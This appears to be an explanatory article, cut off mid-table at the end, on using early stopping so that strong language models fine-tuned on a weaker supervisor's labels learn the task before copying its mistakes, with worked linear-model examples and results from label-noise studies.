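# Early stopping to keep strong models from learning a weak supervisor's mistakes

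## Weak supervisors, strong students and copied mistakes

Early stopping means ending training before a model has fitted its training data as closely as it could. Machine-learning practitioners have long used it to keep models from fitting chance patterns in their data. It is also useful when the training labels come from a less capable model. Those labels contain mistakes, and a capable model that trains on them for long enough can learn to repeat them. In some experiments, the model learns the task first and the mistakes later, so it is more accurate partway through training than at the end.

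The wider subject is weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked in the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether a small language model could supervise a much larger one, and whether the larger one would outperform its supervisor at the task.

### Why anyone would train on a worse model's labels

Developers steer language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of the Burns paper, calls people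 in this position "weak supervisors".

Testing this directly requires a model more capable than its human judges. The OpenAI team instead used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

The large model is trained on the small model's outputs, errors included, so if it fit them perfectly, it would only copy the small model. It might do better because of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has what it needs to judge whether code follows an instruction. If so, the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task is wanted, and flawed labels might be enough for that.

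Burns and colleagues list two gaps in the analogy. First, future models will have been pretrained on a vast amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, whereas the large models in these experiments were not pretrained to predict small models. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a bigger problem with human supervisors than in these experiments. Second, the pretraining data contains much human-level work on the tasks in question, which may make the right answers unusually easy to elicit.

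### The experiment, step by step

1. Split a dataset of examples with true labels (the correct answers) into two halves. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Run the weak supervisor on the second half and record its predictions. These are the weak labels. The supervisor never trained on these examples, so its mistakes on them are the mistakes it would make on new material.
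3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the second half, with the weak labels as targets. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when the labels are right.

All three models then sit the same test, which the experimenters grade with true labels.

Burns and colleagues ran this with models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude, on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets, all converted to yes/no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to give the best first move. The third was reward modelling, here predicting which of two chatbot answers a human had preferred. The weak labels were the supervisor's probabilities (such as 70% yes) on the yes/no questions, but only its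 single most likely move on the chess puzzles.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for such an experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR: the student's gain over the supervisor, divided by the strong ceiling's gain over the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%. Then

PGR = (72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 12 / 30 = 0.4.

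A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

Because PGR is a ratio, a given change in accuracy moves it more when the gap is small. With the 30-point gap above, an improvement of 0.15 in PGR equals 4.5 points of accuracy. If the ceiling were only 65%, the gap would be 5 points, and a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy would move PGR by 0.2.

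In the OpenAI experiments, students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 (a 2019 model) and GPT-4 as the student, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks. On reward modelling, it usually recovered about a tenth.

Researchers still use the same design and the same score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, paired two small open models and spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand on a chat-preference dataset, reaching a best PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, working as autonomous researchers, then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), and an attempt to apply the work to a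 production model brought no statistically significant improvement. A method's PGR is therefore specific to the models and dataset used, and may not hold for other models or datasets.

Those agents also had a server that graded each submission and returned its PGR. Every term in the PGR formula depends on true labels, which experimenters have but withhold from the student. Someone who needed weak supervision because they couldn't get true labels could not compute PGR.

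### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. At each training step, the model makes predictions for a small batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. For the chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on 50,000 puzzles in batches of 32, or about 1,560 steps per epoch, for five epochs, or roughly 7,800 steps in total. They trained the reward models for one epoch, so those students saw each comparison once.

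A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. To choose among checkpoints, developers usually set aside some labelled examples, called a validation set, and never train the model on them. In standard early stopping, they score each checkpoint on this set and either keep the one with the best score or halt the run once the score stops improving.

Early stopping guards against overfitting. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give the usual description of overfitting, in which the loss on the training data keeps falling while the loss on held-out examples rises. Measuring the loss on a validation set detects this, provided the set's labels are right.

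A student trained on weak labels may get steadily better at predicting the supervisor's answers, even on new examples, while getting worse at the task. A validation set with weak labels shows only the improvement. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then began to drop well before the end of the first epoch, when the student had not yet seen any example twice. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, also report significant overfitting to wrong weak labels, in work on three series of language models and two mathematical benchmarks. Some theorists consider early stopping one reason students beat their supervisors at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists it among the existing explanations,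 along with the student's greater capacity and heavier regularization (constraints on how closely the student can fit its labels).

### What a student can do with a wrong label

Suppose the task is to judge whether an answer to a question is correct, and the supervisor mislabels answers to very long prompts. Burns and colleagues created artificial labels with this kind of error by flipping the labels of the longest prompts in a dataset. The student then trains on one long prompt whose answer is correct but whose weak label is "incorrect".

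The student may ignore the label. When training ends it still judges the answer correct, because the other examples and its pretraining outweigh one contrary signal. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, tracked such cases in an image classifier. As training went on, they sorted the mislabelled pictures into those the network classified correctly, those to which it gave the wrong label from the training data, and those it put in some other class altogether. (On a yes/no task there is no other class, so a student either corrects a mistake or repeats it.)

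The student may instead memorize the label, answering "incorrect" for this one prompt while still judging other long prompts properly. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman proposed measuring this by training many models with the example and many without it, then comparing how often the two groups give the example its assigned label. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the score with a picture of a cat labelled "chair". If 95% of the models trained on the picture call it a chair, and 1% of the others do, the memorization score is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. Pure memorization would cause an error only on that picture, but in practice a network that fits a mislabelled example may also get some similar ones wrong.

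Accuracy suffers most if the student learns the pattern behind the label. It then answers "incorrect" for correct answers to long prompts in general, including prompts that weren't in its training set. Feldman's score would be near zero for this kind of error, because removing one example from the training set wouldn't stop the student from getting it wrong. The student would still learn the same pattern from hundreds of other long prompts.

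The type of mistake determines which of these outcomes is possible. A random error can't be predicted from the input, so the student can only ignore it or memorize it. A systematic error follows something in the input, such as length, and a student can learn it and repeat it in new cases. Two supervisors with the same error rate may therefore pass on very different amounts of error. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) calculate this exactly for linear students, a simple class of model. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The results differ because the student can represent the large part of the supervisors' error in only one of the cases.

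A student outputs the same wrong labels on its training data whether it has memorized them or learned the pattern behind them. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, use held-out examples to tell the two apart. They trained small image networks on partly corrupted labels, then drew fresh corrupted labels for pictures the networks had never seen. The networks' predictions tracked the wrong labels on the training pictures but had almost no relation to those on the new ones. This is the result memorization should produce, and it was expected because the corruption depended only on a picture's true class and left no further pattern to learn.

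A similar test for a weak supervisor is to have it label new examples and see how often the student makes the same mistakes. Suppose there are 100 yes/no test questions, and the accuracies are the same as before, 60% for the supervisor and 72% for the student. The student could get 72 right by keeping 57 of the supervisor's 60 correct answers and correcting 15 of its 40 mistakes. It would then repeat the other 25 mistakes and agree with the supervisor on 57 + 25 = 82 questions. A student with no errors would agree with this supervisor on 60, so any agreement above 60 has to come from shared mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means that even students that beat their supervisors were copying some of the errors.

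### When to halt if nobody can check the answers

Suppose the student with 72% accuracy is the checkpoint at step 2,000 and training continues. By step 6,000, the student keeps 59 of the supervisor's 60 correct answers but corrects only 5 of its 40 mistakes. Its accuracy has fallen to 64% and its PGR from 0.4 to about 0.13, while its agreement with the supervisor has risen from 82% to 94%. A developer whose validation set has weak labels sees only the agreement, so they follow the standard rule and keep the checkpoint from step 6,000.

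A developer with true labels could easily choose when to stop training. Burns and colleagues did this as a measurement, a procedure known as oracle early stopping, and on the language tasks it raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. They call it cheating and say it "does not constitute a valid method". The method is meant for tasks where people can't supply the right answers, so the developer must choose the stopping step using only the inputs, the weak labels and the student's own predictions at each checkpoint.

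## Why a network can learn the task before it learns the label errors

Early stopping can help only if the student learns the task faster than it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Networks often do this when the mistakes are random. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted correct labels, so they knew which labels were wrong and could observe how the network responded to them.

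### Networks can fit meaningless labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with a random one. An image network with about 1.65 million parameters still matched 100% of the random labels on the 50,000 training pictures. It scored 9.78% on test pictures, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, and scored 85.75% on the test.

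Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones and required no retuning. On ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.20% of completely random labels. When the team corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted every label, and the final test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

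A network that can memorize 50,000 meaningless labels can also memorize every mistake a weak supervisor makes. If such a network gets the task right at some point during training despite the wrong labels, it must be because it learns the task before it learns the errors. "Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" also reports results for early stopping with the true labels. Early stopping didn't help on CIFAR-10, but it may have helped on ImageNet when other forms of regularization were switched off.

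### Shared patterns come first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tracked networks throughout training in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the rest.

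One explanation is that real examples share patterns. Thousands of handwritten sevens have strokes in common, so a training step on one of them also improves the network's answers for the others. A step on a seven labelled "two" makes a change that helps with hardly any other picture, and steps on the correctly labelled sevens keep undoing it. The network can fit the wrong label only by learning something peculiar to that one picture.

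Two of their other measurements fit this account. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and checked which examples it got wrong. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, which suggests that some fit the common patterns much better than others. With random data, the examples differed far less in how often the network got them wrong. They also found that adding training examples increased the time needed to fit noisy data much more than real data. New real examples mostly repeat patterns the network has already learned, so they add less time than random examples, which it has to memorize.

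Random errors also partly cancel out. Suppose the task is to classify pictures of the ten digits, and someone replaces 80% of the labels with a wrong digit chosen at random. Among the sevens, 20% still have the label "seven", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 9%. "Seven" is therefore the most common label for pictures that look like sevens, so a network that has learned only the broad pattern will answer correctly.

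Baygorrea and Gomes found that small image networks learned the true classes before they memorized wrong labels. After five epochs, the networks gave the true class for 96% of the mislabelled training pictures when 20% of the labels were corrupt, and for 83% when 80% were. They repeated the wrong label for at most 3%. Accuracy on test pictures peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorization of the wrong labels began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete around epochs 18 to 23, and by epoch 200 the networks repeated at least 96% of the wrong labels. Someone who waited for signs of memorization would therefore have stopped several epochs after the best checkpoint.

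A weak supervisor's systematic errors don't cancel out in the same way. If the supervisor labels most correct answers to long prompts "incorrect", the broad pattern in those labels is itself wrong.

### Pretrained language models

The students in weak-to-strong experiments have already learned a great deal before they see any weak labels, and this seems to make them more resistant to random errors. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to find names of people, places and organizations in news text. They shuffled up to half of the training labels. Training went through three phases:

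1. Fitting: accuracy rose quickly on both the training and the validation data.
2. Settling: neither changed much for several epochs. BERT disregarded the wrong labels almost entirely.
3. Memorization: accuracy on the training labels rose again as BERT fitted the wrong ones, and validation accuracy fell.

During the settling phase, validation performance with 30% label noise was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. More noise shortened the phase, but Tänzer and colleagues concluded that the exact stopping point mattered less for these models than for others, since any epoch on the plateau would do. Two other pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, went through the same phases. Pretraining mattered, because a copy of BERT with random starting weights had no plateau. But it was not enough on its own, because an image network that the team had pretrained on pictures and then fine-tuned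 on CIFAR-10 had no plateau either.

After four epochs, splitting the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group also identified the wrong labels with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 94% to 98%, depending on the noise level. This works because the model's predictions at that stage still differ from the wrong labels, so those examples have high loss.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, found a similar order in larger models, although their training data contained no deliberate errors. They fine-tuned 8- and 9-billion-parameter models on worked solutions to mathematics problems and regularly sampled the models' answers to the training questions. On some questions, a model first reached the right answer by its own steps and only later reproduced the training solution word for word,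 while on others it went straight from wrong answers to copying. The accuracy a model reached before it began to copy closely predicted its test accuracy, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.88 and 0.97 across model and dataset pairs. How much a model could solve before copying depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, so the order of learning depends partly on how developers train the model.

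Memorizing wrong labels doesn't always make a network worse at the task, however. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong sums. By step 4,000 it gave the true answer to nearly all of the mislabelled problems, though it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong labels, and by the end it repeated them almost perfectly, but it could still add new numbers with almost no errors. Measurements inside the network suggest why. On the mislabelled problems, an intermediate layer still held the true answer about half of the time, and the last layer then replaced it with the memorized one. With so few label errors, all of them random, stopping early would have made almost no difference to the model's accuracy on new problems.

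Higher error rates do hurt pretrained models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports what happened when its authors flipped labels in a set of positive and negative reviews:

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

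The table gives the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning, from *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026). One Llama-2 score is higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, so small differences probably mean little. The large drops at 40% are expected on a yes/no task, where labels become useless once half of them are wrong. Because the scores come from the end of training, they can't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better.

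The most worrying result for weak supervision comes from *NoiseBench* (2024), which compared real annotation errors with simulated ones, again on the task of finding names in text. Models memorized the simulated errors after a delay, as in the experiments of Tänzer and colleagues, but began memorizing the real errors immediately. This happened with errors made by crowd workers and with errors made by a language model, which is the closest of these cases to a weak supervisor. Real errors presumably follow patterns that a model can learn as readily as it learns the task.

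### Fast and slow directions in a linear model

We can calculate when early stopping helps a linear model. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of input features, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between predictions and labels. Gradient descent adjusts them in small steps. Gradient flow is the limit as the step size approaches zero, where the weights change continuously. Time t in gradient flow corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so 320 steps of size 0.01 reach about t = 3.2.

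The features can be recombined into directions that are uncorrelated across the training examples. The weight along each direction then changes independently of the others. Call that weight u, and let it start at zero. Three numbers determine what happens to it:

- r, the rate, is the average squared size of the inputs along this direction. The more the inputs vary along it, the faster the model learns it.
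- a is the true coefficient, the weight that the true labels would lead to.
- e is the label error, the amount by which the weak labels move the best-fitting weight away from a.

Training pulls u towards a + e, because that is the weight that fits the weak labels best. The pull is proportional to the remaining distance:

du/dt = r(a + e − u)

The remaining distance therefore shrinks exponentially, and

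u = s(a + e), where s = 1 − exp(−rt).

The fraction s starts at 0 and approaches 1. It gets there quickly if r is large and slowly if r is small. What matters for the task is the distance from a, not from a + e, and subtracting a gives

u − a = se − (1 − s)a.

The term (1 − s)a is the part of the task that the model hasn't learned yet, and se is the part of the label error that it has already absorbed. Squaring this distance and adding up over all directions gives the total error:

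D(t) = Σ [se − (1 − s)a]²

During training, the contribution falls from a² to 0 in a direction with a true coefficient a and no label error, and rises from 0 to e² in a direction with a label error e and nothing to learn. Stopping early therefore helps when the network learns the useful directions quickly and the contaminated ones slowly, but does little if the label errors lie in directions it learns quickly.

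Random label errors tend to harm the slow directions most. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) gives the exact error of gradient flow when each of n labels has independent noise with variance σ². The formula implies that e² averages σ²/(nr), so a direction with r = 0.05 picks up 20 times as much squared error on average as one with r = 1. The inputs hardly vary along the slow direction, so the model needs a large weight there to fit even small fluctuations in the labels.

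The expression also depends on n, the number of examples. Doubling n halves the average e² from random noise, because the errors average out. A systematic error, such as mislabelling long prompts, recurs in every new batch, so its e stays the same however many examples the supervisor labels.

### A worked example

Take two directions. Direction one is fast and carries the whole task: r = 1, a = 1, e = 0. Direction two is slow and carries only label error: r = 0.05, a = 0, e = 0.5. The total error is

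D(t) = exp(−2t) + 0.25 (1 − exp(−0.05t))².

| Time t | Task not yet learned | Label error absorbed | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.001 | 0.136 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.247 | 0.247 |

The error reaches its minimum of about 0.007 near t = 3.2, when the model has learned 96% of the task coefficient and 15% of the label error. After that, the model learns mostly label error, and the total error rises towards 0.25. Training to the end leaves about 35 times as much error as stopping at the minimum, even though the fit to the weak labels improves throughout.

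The best time to stop also depends on the measure of error. D(t) adds up errors in the coefficients. The average squared error of the predictions on new inputs is the same sum with each direction's contribution multiplied by its r, since a wrong coefficient matters less where inputs hardly vary. The second direction then counts for only a twentieth as much. The error still falls and then rises, but its minimum comes over 40% later, at about t = 4.6, where it is roughly 0.0006. It then rises towards 0.0125.

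### The likeness to ridge regression

Ridge regression is an older way to keep a linear model from fitting noise. It trains to the end but adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, so that large weights have to earn their place. Its solution along each direction is

u = [r/(r + λ)](a + e).

The ridge regression solution has the same form as the early-stopped solution, with r/(r + λ) in place of 1 − exp(−rt). Both fractions are close to 1 for fast directions and close to 0 for slow ones. A short training time acts like a large penalty, and the natural match is λ = 1/t. Ali and colleagues proved that with this match and random label noise, gradient flow's error in estimating the coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any training time and any inputs.

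Early stopping and the penalty are similar but not interchangeable. In the example, a penalty of λ = 1/3.2 keeps 76% of the task coefficient and 14% of the label error, while early stopping keeps 96% and 15%. Even the best penalty, near λ = 0.14, leaves a total error of about 0.032, over four times the minimum for early stopping. The exponential in early stopping separates fast directions from slow ones more sharply, which helps in this example because the whole task is in the fast direction.

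Stopping early may add nothing if training already penalizes large weights strongly enough. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that once the ridge penalty passes a certain strength, stopping before convergence no longer reduces the expected error. Developers often fine-tune with weight decay, which penalizes large weights in much the same way, so the benefit of stopping early may depend on how strong the weight decay is. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, can also slow memorization. Arpit and colleagues found that, of the regularizers they tried, dropout was the most effective at hindering the fit to random labels without hurting accuracy on real ones.

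### What carries over to fine-tuning

A language model is not linear in its inputs, but the same equations apply approximately if fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, because the model's outputs then change roughly in proportion to the changes in the weights. Theorists have used this approximation to explain why large networks often fit clean labels before noisy ones. For a fine-tuned student, u would be the change from the pretrained model, so it would start at zero, and a would be the change that the task requires.

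Pretraining would then determine how quickly the model learns in each direction. A model that already strongly represents the difference between true and false statements needs only a small adjustment to start reporting it, so the task lies in a direction the model learns quickly. This would explain why BERT's plateau disappeared when Tänzer and colleagues started from random weights, although they did not test the explanation in these terms.

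The distinction between random and systematic errors should carry over as well. In the OpenAI experiments, Burns and colleagues saw accuracy fall within the first epoch, before the student had seen any example twice. Memorizing individual labels is an unlikely cause, since that took several passes through the data in the experiments with random errors. A systematic error in a direction the student learns more slowly is a better explanation, because each new example repeats the error and the student can keep learning it without seeing the same prompt again.

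The example's time scale does not carry over to real networks, so a developer cannot use it to work out whether t = 3.2 means 200 steps or 20,000 for a particular student. The rates of a real network change as its internal features change, and common training algorithms such as Adam adjust the step size separately for each weight, which can speed up learning in directions that would otherwise be slow. Developers also usually lower the learning rate during a run, so a late checkpoint may be less far along than its step number suggests.

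Networks do not always learn the task before the label errors. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the correct ones, and the same happened with handwritten digits. Liu and Lu trained on the full dataset at every step, and they explain that each wrong label can then pull the weights more strongly than a correct one. Weak-to-strong students normally train on small batches, so this result may not apply to them, but it shows that whether a network learns the task first depends on the training procedure. The addition networks had still learned the rule. When Liu and Lu kept only the dominant frequency in each unit's weights, test accuracy was nearly perfect, even after training with 80% wrong labels.

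Squared error can also get worse while accuracy stays the same. A yes/no answer stays correct as long as the model's probability is on the right side of 50%, so a student can learn a good deal of the label error before any of its answers change. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar gap between loss and answer quality in ordinary fine-tuning. Validation loss fell until about the second epoch and then rose, while scores for the quality of the models' answers went up and stayed up. So a rising loss is weak evidence that a student has begun to get more answers wrong, even when the validation labels are right.

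### When error falls a second time

The two-direction curve falls once and rises once, but real training curves sometimes fall again. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, called this epoch-wise double descent. They trained image networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, for up to 4,000 epochs. In the smallest networks, test error fell throughout. In medium-sized ones, which could only just fit the training labels, it fell and then rose, so it was better to stop early. In large ones, it fell, rose to a peak around the point where the network had fitted nearly all the training labels, and fell again. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the error at the end was lower than at the first minimum, so stopping there would have been worse.

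Nakkiran and colleagues suggested that longer training makes a model effectively more complex, and that error peaks when the model has just enough capacity to fit the data. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, gave a different explanation, which follows from the sum over directions. The error in each direction can fall and then rise, and if this happens at different times for different directions, the total error can fall, rise and fall again.

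The total can fall a second time if the example has a third direction that is very slow and free of label error, with r = 0.001, a = 0.6 and e = 0. This direction contributes 0.36 at the start and almost as much at t = 3.3, where the total now has its first minimum of about 0.365. The total climbs to about 0.55 near t = 75 as the model absorbs the label error in direction two, then falls towards 0.25 as the model slowly learns direction three. Training to the end therefore gives a lower total than stopping at the first minimum. If the third coefficient is 0.3 instead of 0.6, stopping early is better, because the first minimum is about 0.097 and the total still ends at 0.25. Continued training helps only if learning the slow part of the task lowers the total by more than the label error absorbed in the meantime raises it.

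In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) reached a similar conclusion from a linear model that learns noisy directions quickly and clean ones slowly, and tested it on image networks. Double descent appeared only when more than about 2.5% of the labels were wrong. At the higher noise levels they tried, up to 10%, the second minimum in test error was no lower than the first. Simple stopping rules therefore failed only in a middle range of noise. That range probably depends on the network and the training settings, since Nakkiran and colleagues found a lower second minimum at 10%.

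Heckel and Yilmaz also showed that the second fall can be avoided. They changed the step sizes of different layers so that the separate minima came at about the same time. This removed the double descent and improved the best early-stopped network.

A weak-to-strong student is unlikely to be trained long enough by accident to reach a second fall in test error. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned for one to five epochs, while Nakkiran and colleagues trained for thousands. The experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues also used random label errors, which a large network can memorize one by one while still classifying new pictures correctly. Further training doesn't offer the same benefit to a student that has learned to mark down correct answers to long prompts, because training on the weak labels keeps reinforcing that mistake.

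## Checking whether the supervisor's errors can be avoided by stopping early

Early stopping worked in the two-direction example because the whole task was in the fast direction and all of the label error was in the slow one. If a student learns the supervisor's mistakes as quickly as the task, there is no stage of training when it has learned the task but not the mistakes.

### Moving the label error to the fast direction

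Keep the fast direction's rate at r = 1 and its true coefficient at a = 1, but give it a label error of e = −0.5 and leave the slow direction empty. Training now pulls the weight towards a + e = 0.5 instead of 1, and the total error becomes

D(t) = [−0.5s − (1 − s)]² = (1 − 0.5s)², where s = 1 − exp(−t).

As s goes from 0 to 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.25. It is 0.47 at t = 1, 0.27 at t = 3.2 (the best stopping time in the original example) and 0.25 by t = 10. The weight moves closer to the true value throughout training but never reaches it, so stopping early only makes the student worse. This result depends on the sign of e. If e were +0.5, the weight would pass through the true value on its way to 1.5, and stopping at that moment would remove the error entirely.

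Halving a single weight doesn't change any yes/no answers by itself. A supervisor that marks down correct answers to long prompts does change them, because it gives the student a reason to use prompt length, whose true coefficient is 0. Suppose the task direction has r = 1, a = 1 and e = 0, and the length direction has a = 0 and e = −0.5. The benefit of stopping early then depends on how fast the student learns to use length:

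| Rate of the length direction | Lowest total error | Time of the lowest error | Error after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | t = 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | t = 1.6 | 0.25 |
| 2 or more | 0.25 | end of training | 0.25 |

The fully trained student is equally wrong in all three rows, so we can't tell from its final score whether an earlier checkpoint was better. If the student learns length at least twice as fast as the task, no earlier checkpoint is better.

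### The same error rate with and without a pattern

Burns and colleagues trained students on labels whose errors they had designed. They extracted the numbers that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes internally for a set of science questions. The student was a linear classifier that used all of these numbers, and each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of them, so the student could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes exactly. The student ended up little more accurate than its supervisor. When they instead randomly flipped true labels to produce the same error rate, the student became far more accurate than its labels.

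They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it filtered out the random flips but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

In an extreme case, every prompt ended with a sentence giving the weak label, so the strong model could copy the supervisor by reading only the last line. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

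Burns and colleagues fine-tuned students on several sets of labels with identical error rates. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved at first and then picked up its errors. They picked up errors much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout. Early stopping may therefore be unnecessary for random errors in a run of one or two epochs, because they do little harm until the student has had time to memorize them. In short runs, early stopping helps most when the student can learn the errors but learns them more slowly than the task.

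Whether an error has a learnable pattern also depends on the student. According to Li and Cai, a student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses features that correlate with an answer in the training data but don't determine it. In its theory, the student picks up fewer of these features from the supervisor when the two models represent them differently. A mistake that looks systematic to a person may therefore be close to random for a particular student, and only an experiment with that student can show whether it is.

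### Early stopping on real labelling mistakes

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared random errors with errors from weak supervision, which here meant keyword rules. To label news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, for example, one rule assigned the topic "Africa" using a list of African countries and their capitals. Such a rule makes the same mistake every time a misleading word appears. For random errors, they corrupted the labels of English news articles (AG-News) and film reviews (IMDB). The table gives BERT's accuracy on correctly labelled test data, in per cent:

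| Dataset | Wrong labels | Trained until the loss converged | Stopped early | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 40%, random | 84.5 | 92.4 | 94.4 |
| AG-News | 70%, random | 43.8 | 85.5 | 94.4 |
| IMDB | 40%, random | 65.1 | 85.9 | 94.0 |
| Yorùbá | 33%, keyword rules | 63.9 | 64.7 | 74.5 |
| Hausa | 50%, keyword rules | 47.0 | 47.0 | 83.6 |

Early stopping nearly doubled accuracy on AG-News with 70% random labels, but it made no difference on Hausa and almost none on Yorùbá. Zhu and colleagues chose the stopping point using validation data with the same kind of errors as the training data, but this doesn't explain the poor results on the two African languages, where correct validation labels would have added only one or two points.

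The losses on individual training examples may explain this. When training stopped on AG-News with 70% random labels, a wrongly labeled example had a higher loss than a correctly labeled one more than 90% of the time. The figure was significantly lower for the keyword labels, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that BERT was fitting correct and wrong labels at similar rates.

The datasets in this comparison differ in more than the type of error. AG-News had 108,000 training articles, while the Yorùbá data had only 1,340 headlines and the Hausa data 2,045. In the Hausa data, the correct label was also no longer the most common one for headlines on the topic "Nigeria". In AG-News, the correct label was still the most common even with 70% random errors, because 30% of each topic's labels were correct and each of the three wrong topics had only about 23%. Later attempts to improve on early stopping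 with the same headlines achieved little. The best method in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) added about two points for Hausa and three for Yorùbá.

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences in *NoisyAG-News*. Sixty annotators labelled 50,000 AG-News articles, three people to an article. By combining the three labels in different ways, the team made training sets with about 10%, 20% and 38% wrong labels. They then made matching sets with random errors. One version reproduced how often the annotators confused each pair of topics, but chose the articles at random. Another spread the errors evenly over the topics. BERT's test accuracy was 93.4% with true labels, and with errors it was:

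| Wrong labels | Annotators' errors | Random articles, same topic confusions | Random articles, errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0 | 92.9 | 92.7 |
| 20% | 85.8 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| 38% | 77.4 | 87.9 | 91.6 |

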